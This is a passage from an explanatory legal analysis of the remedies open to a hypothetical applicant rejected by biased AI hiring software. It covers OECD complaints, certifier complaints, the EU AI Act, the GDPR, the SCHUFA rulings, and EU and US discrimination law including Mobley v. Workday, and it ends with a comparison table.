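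A case against Uber is the closest to Eva's. An alliance of app-based transport workers complained to the Dutch office in April 2021, partly about how the company blocked drivers' accounts. In May 2025 the office found that Uber's practices fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and grievance procedures, particularly given the risks of algorithmic decisions and alleged racial bias, and it made recommendations, including on a living wage. The process took four years, and the office has no power to award the drivers money.

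OECD Watch's *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026) acknowledges that many complaints have contributed to remedy or changed business practices. But it finds that National Contact Points' performance varies between countries, and it argues that only binding regulation will achieve justice for victims.

### A complaint to the certifier

Eva could also complain to the body that certified the supplier, if she can find out who the supplier is. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for these certifiers, requires them to have a procedure for complaints about the companies they certify. The certifier has to consider whether the complaint reveals a weakness in the supplier's management system, and it can audit the supplier at short notice.

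The auditors would compare the software's selection ratio of 0.60 with the supplier's own target. If the supplier missed its target, or ignored earlier complaints about career gaps, it could eventually lose its certificate. The auditors cannot make the retailer reconsider Eva or pay her. If the certifier ignores her and is accredited, she can complain to the body that accredited it.

A National Contact Point may also examine a certification organisation. In 2022 the British office found that Bonsucro, which certifies sustainable sugar, had breached the OECD Guidelines by readmitting a Thai sugar company without adequate human rights checks. The complainants had accused the company of abuses in Cambodia. Bonsucro and the complainants resumed talks and reached an agreement in 2025, six years after the complaint. Bonsucro is a membership organisation, so an office might treat a commercial AI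 certifier differently.

### What the AI Act offers before December 2027

The EU's AI Act covers Eva's situation more directly than any of these texts, but few of the relevant duties apply yet. The rules on biased training data, human oversight and telling applicants about the software take effect on 2 December 2027.

Eva can already complain to the relevant national authority under Article 85, which since August 2026 has allowed complaints from anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* describes a separate online tool for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises. These include AI in very large platforms such as LinkedIn, and most systems whose supplier also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Eva would have to give her name and describe the suspected breach.

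A harmed person would have difficulty finding a breach to complain about. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists the rules that authorities could enforce from that date: the bans then in force, the duties on general-purpose models, the transparency rules and the AI literacy requirement. None of the bans covers software just because it ranks CVs in a biased way.

Eva might also ask for an explanation under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that a person makes using the system's output, so the retailer could not avoid it by having a recruiter approve the rejection.

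It is doubtful whether anyone can use this right yet. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, postpones the article that defines which systems are high-risk, but not Article 86. The exemption for older systems with an unchanged design may also cover more than the high-risk rules. Article 111, as published on EUR-Lex, limits when "this Regulation shall apply" to them. Read literally, that exempts the retailer from the duty to explain and everything else in the Act except the bans. Eva could reply that lawmakers would not have let a right begin in 2026 if nobody could use it, but the wording favours the retailer.

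Eva's position may not improve in December 2027, because the exemption continues if the supplier does not change the design. If the supplier redesigns the software, she could demand an explanation of a later rejection and complain that the supplier had not dealt with bias in its data.

The authority could then impose a fine. For most breaches by a large company, the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A supplier with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €60 million. Eva would receive none of it, and the Act gives her no right to compensation. Fines imposed by the AI Office go into the EU's budget.

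The Act may help her more through another public body. Article 77 lets authorities that enforce equality law obtain documents about an AI system through the national authority, which can request them from the supplier or the employer. An equality body could use the supplier's test results to support a discrimination case. But the supplier may not have to produce those documents until the high-risk duties begin.

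### What data protection law gives her now

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and makes no exception for older software. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) and other studies explain, Article 22 restricts significant decisions that a company makes solely by automated means, with exceptions such as when the person has given explicit consent. Even then, the person can usually demand a review by someone at the company, give their own view and contest the decision.

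Nobody at the retailer opened Eva's application, so the article probably covers her. It would not cover her if a recruiter had properly considered the software's recommendation. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's advice. The article applies only if the employee merely rubber-stamps that advice.

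The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If recruiters nearly always follow the software's ranking, Workday's argument that they make the final decision would therefore be weaker under the GDPR. Eva would still need evidence that they follow it. She would also normally have to pursue the retailer, because recruitment suppliers usually process applicants' data on the employer's behalf.

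The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract after relying on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check had used her data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough. If a company says the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person can see.

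Before this ruling, scholars disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, because the phrase appears only in its non-binding preamble. The court also suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. The retailer might therefore have to tell Eva that the software would have passed her if she had not had a three-year gap.

Contesting the decision may achieve less. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) quotes earlier research that found the GDPR "barely articulated" the right to contest. The retailer could have a recruiter look at Eva's application and reject it again. She could complain to the data protection authority, which can fine the retailer, or claim compensation in court for damage the breach caused. But her rights cover her own data, so she could not use them to find out how many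 men and women the software had passed.

### Discrimination law and the case against Workday

EU law already prohibits an employer from using an apparently neutral criterion that puts women at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that the criterion is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Eva does not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. If she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the retailer must prove that it did not discriminate.

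Obtaining those facts is the hard part. In the *Meister* case of 2012, the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. But it added that if an employer refused to disclose any information, a national court could count that refusal against the employer. An explanation under the GDPR could give Eva the missing fact. If the retailer admits that the software penalises career gaps, she could combine that admission with public statistics on who takes career breaks. A court might then require the retailer to justify the criterion, and could award her compensation if the retailer failed to do so.

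In the United States, a disparate impact claim alleges that a practice disadvantages a protected group without justification. The Mobley case against Workday is testing such claims against a software supplier. Lawyers at Duane Morris explain in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that under the June 2026 ruling on Californian law, a company that screens applicants as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discrimination. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July the judge refused to let Workday appeal early against a separate ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

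The next major decision, after the hearing on 9 March 2027, is whether applicants can sue together. The plaintiffs already have a group claim about age, and they also want to represent a much larger group, potentially millions of people, in claims about race, sex, age and disability. Workday has asked the judge to stop both group actions. If it succeeds, applicants would have to sue individually, which few could afford.

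Workday argues that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most applicants for any job are rejected or hear nothing. Bias would appear in how often each group succeeded.

Neither side has produced those rates, and the plaintiffs have struggled to get the data. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law (2026) explains that the customers own this data under their contracts, so Workday does not legally control it. But some customers had told the plaintiffs to get it from Workday.

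Applicants in the United States can expect little help from federal agencies on this kind of claim. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supported Mobley earlier in the case. However, Bloomberg Government reports that in April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. The order does not stop applicants from suing.

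### Whether an assurance report helps Eva or the companies

The supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives Eva little useful evidence because it contains no selection rates. A bias test that found a ratio of 0.60 would be much more useful. It would show that the software disadvantaged women and, if the supplier kept selling it unchanged, that the supplier did so knowingly.

The Workday case shows how a company can keep such a test from the people suing it. The same magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, covered Workday's bias-testing data. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, the judge relied on Workday's statements that its lawyers had selected the data, that the tests were for legal advice and not business use, and that it had not given the data to a regulator.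 She held that Workday did not waive the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet. The plaintiffs' argument that Workday had shared some test data with an outside auditor also did not persuade her.

Maatman and colleagues advise companies to put their lawyers in charge of bias testing. This might encourage a company to look harder for problems, since it need not fear that its tests will become evidence against it. But it also lets the company tell customers that it tests for bias while withholding the results from rejected applicants. Under the judge's reasoning, a company would find it harder to protect tests from disclosure if it ran them to satisfy a regulator or win customers. Dutch courts have their own rules on evidence, so Eva might fare better or worse.

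The certificate is also weak as a defence, because it is evidence that the supplier took care, and an employer can discriminate indirectly without being careless. It might persuade an authority to reduce a fine, or help to rebut a claim of deliberate discrimination. But to justify penalising career gaps, the retailer would need evidence that doing so is an appropriate and necessary way to choose good shift managers. A study comparing the software's scores with employees' later performance would be more relevant, but ISO/IEC 42001 does not require one.

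Since October 2026, a Connecticut law has also barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### The five questions answered

The table applies the five questions to Eva's case. The last row assumes she applied for a similar job in the United States.

| Instrument | Who must act? | What must they do? | Is the duty in force? | Who can check, and punish a breach? | What can Eva obtain? |
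|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Principles and Universal Guidelines | Retailer and supplier | Avoid unfair bias; under the Guidelines, also leave the final decision to a person | No, neither is binding | Nobody | Nothing |
| OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises | Retailer, and supplier if multinational | Find, prevent and remedy harm | Voluntary for companies; governments must run the offices | A National Contact Point can examine the case but not punish | Mediation and perhaps a published finding |
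| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Supplier | Meet the standard and follow its own policies and targets | While it holds the certificate | The certifier, which can withdraw the certificate | An investigation of her complaint |
| AI Act, unchanged software | Retailer and supplier | Obey the bans, which do not cover her case | Bans yes; right to an explanation doubtful | National authority or AI Office | Probably nothing |
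| AI Act, new or redesigned software | Retailer and supplier | Address bias in data, oversee the system, inform and explain | From 2 December 2027 | National authority or AI Office, with fines | An explanation |
| GDPR | Mainly the retailer | Explain automated decisions and allow human review | Yes | Data protection authority and courts | An explanation, a review and compensation for proven damage |
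| EU discrimination law | Retailer | Justify any criterion that disadvantages women | Yes | Courts, often with help from an equality body | Compensation |
| US discrimination law | Employer, and possibly the supplier | Avoid unjustified disparate impact | Yes | Courts | Possibly compensation, if she can get the evidence |
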